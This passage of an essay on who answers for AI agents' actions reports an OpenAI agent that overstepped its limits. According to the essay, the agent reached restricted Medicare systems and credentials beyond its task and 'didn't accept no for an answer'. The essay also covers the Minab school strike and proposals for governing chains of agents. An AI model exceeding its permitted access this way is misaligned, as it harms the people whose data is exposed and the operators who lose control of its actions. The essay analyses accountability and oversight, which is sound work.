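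| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have heard |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia. It knew for the last 29 of those days and may not have known before then. Its first account was also incomplete. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

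The three tests are unusually easy to apply here because OpenAI was the user, the approver, the employer and the developer. It set the task, chose to run a model with fewer safeguards and gave it access to the internet. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff, which suggests the company could have prevented at least some of it. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says disconnecting the computer from the internet would have been enough. The government had a smaller part. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

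Albanese also said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", which makes the agent sound like the culprit. Loris Degioanni, a cybersecurity executive, describes agents more usefully in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. In Degioanni's view, an agent's autonomy starts with the tasks, tools and access a human gives it, and much of its apparent independence is the agent filling gaps that humans left. OpenAI intended its model to use only published statistics but had left it able to do otherwise.

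OpenAI has accepted that it has to explain itself. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October at a parliamentary hearing, where its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

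Legal liability has not followed. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it isn't clear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police told parliament that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence, but an agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. He said a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had that intent or knowledge, although the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Matthias's gap therefore exists here in the criminal law, but OpenAI doesn't dispute that it was responsible.

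The Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations for closing this gap and plans to bring legislation to parliament in 2027. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed behaved harmfully and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. A court would judge the company's precautions and could ignore what the agent meant to do. The suggested wording covers companies that develop models, so it might not apply to a business that carelessly deploys someone else's. Companies would also have to report such incidents. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome this requirement and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

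### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Reports of the death toll differ. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives 123 children, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, American lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in late November, when Banner and Backbone's podcast notes, *Palantalk*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the incident remained under investigation. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials.

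In the earliest detailed account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed people for the strike. Former military officials said the site was probably on a target list that analysts had built up over decades. The analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

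Bloomberg later reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's report. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposed target, and all remained confident that it was military. They had a few days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the site.

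Accounts differ most about Maven, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and helping planners choose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. The Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Its chief technology officer has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

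These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. None says that software ordered the strike, and those that explain the mistake trace it to an outdated record. They disagree about whether Maven proposed the site and whether anyone could reasonably have expected Maven to notice the mistake. Petraeus's belief, if correct, establishes who had the authority but not what that person could have known.

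According to Bloomberg, the analyst in 2019 had the knowledge but apparently could not change the record that mattered. The commanders had the authority but trusted the record. Whoever set the schedule and cut the civilian-harm team could have known that less time and fewer people would mean weaker checks. Palantir's share of the responsibility depends on what it had led its customers to expect. After the strike, it built tools that re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies, according to the Hindustan Times. This shows that such checks were possible, but not that the company was obliged to provide them earlier. The tracing condition fails because no one person had both the knowledge and the authority.

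The five layers of review gave less protection than they could have because the reviewers shared a blind spot, as AI systems that check each other's work can. If each reviewer had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a wrong record, five who checked independently would all miss it about 17 per cent of the time. Five who relied on the same record, and so noticed or missed the same things, would all miss it 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

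Both the facts and the legal position are unsettled. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but its report isn't binding. The American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World published *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Rules on autonomous weapons are little help, because the definition under discussion at the UN covers systems that select and attack a target without human intervention. *Banner and Backbone* points out that this excludes software like Maven, which advises the people who decide. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI may catch outdated records, but staff could come to rely on it too, as some reportedly did on Maven.

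### Agents that delegate to agents

Responsibility gets harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the workshop owner asks his agent to collect overdue payments. The agent hands the messages to a second agent, which hires an outside service to send texts, and at six in the morning the service texts a customer threatening court action. Each agent did roughly what the one before it had asked. If each hand-over preserves the owner's meaning 95 per cent of the time, three hand-overs preserve it 86 per cent of the time and five preserve it 77 per cent.

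Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and say that current agent systems mostly just split up tasks. They borrow from management theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking about them. Today's agents accept almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can travel down the whole chain. The three Google DeepMind researchers propose several remedies:

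- An agent that passes on a task should pass on only the permissions that the task needs. The texting service would get phone numbers and approved wording, with no power to threaten anyone.
- Each agent should check the work of the agent it hired and vouch for it to the one above, leaving a signed record.
- Agents should stop and question a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous in context, or ask a human to confirm it.
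- At set points, especially before irreversible steps, a "liability firebreak" should apply. The agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from the person at the top.

Narrower permissions are the most convincing of these, because they limit the damage even when nobody notices a mistake. Hattie's point about legal personality exposes a problem with the firebreak. An agent has no money and can't be sued, so when it "accepts liability", some company has to cover that liability. If no company will, every firebreak becomes a request for approval, and people tend to approve those without much scrutiny. The scheme could still work if firebreaks were rare, and they might be, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible. Nobody has yet tried the paper's framework on real chains of agents.

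### One name on the work

Many companies prefer a simpler rule, which is to keep a named person answerable for the outcome however much an agent does. GitLab, which makes software development tools, recommends this in its guide *Working with agents*. The guide also advises giving an agent more autonomy only as far as people can verify its work. GitLab reasons that optional reviews tend to disappear under time pressure, so a company has to decide deliberately where people stay involved.

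Some experimental evidence suggests that answering for a result makes people more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from relying on the aid. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect. Naming someone to answer for the number of invoices processed may therefore not make that person more careful.

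Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about crashes in which a human and a car shared the driving. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more. When both did, they blamed the car less than they otherwise would, and blamed the human more than the car. This is an experimental example of the moral crumple zone, and it suggests that people who agree to answer for an AI agent's work risk taking most of the blame when both they and the agent make mistakes.

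People who delegate a decision seem to be punished less when the outcome is bad. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one player either choose between an even and an unfair split of money or pass that choice to someone else. When the split was unfair, the losers mostly punished whoever had made the final choice and largely spared the player who had delegated it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) that people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

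Delegators may take advantage of this. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could leave the reporting to a machine and tell it only whether to favour accuracy or profit.

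These results suggest that people will blame an approver who makes a mistake alongside an agent and go easy on the manager who set the agent up. A liability firebreak could make this worse, because the human who clicks yes at the end becomes the person who made the final choice. The rule of the named person has the same weakness if the person named is whoever happens to be reviewing the output. But these results come from short games and imagined crashes, and the public may assign blame differently when an organisation is easy to see. In the Medicare case, the prime minister took his complaint to Altman, and no individual engineer became the public face of the breach.

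Both remedies work better if a company names the responsible person before the work starts and that person passes the three tests. The accountant could reasonably answer for the reconciliation if the firm gives her time to test the script and access to someone who can read the code, and lets her go back to matching by hand if she isn't satisfied. If the firm gives her none of these, it should name the director who decided to automate the work, and he should reply to the auditor's letter about the £840.
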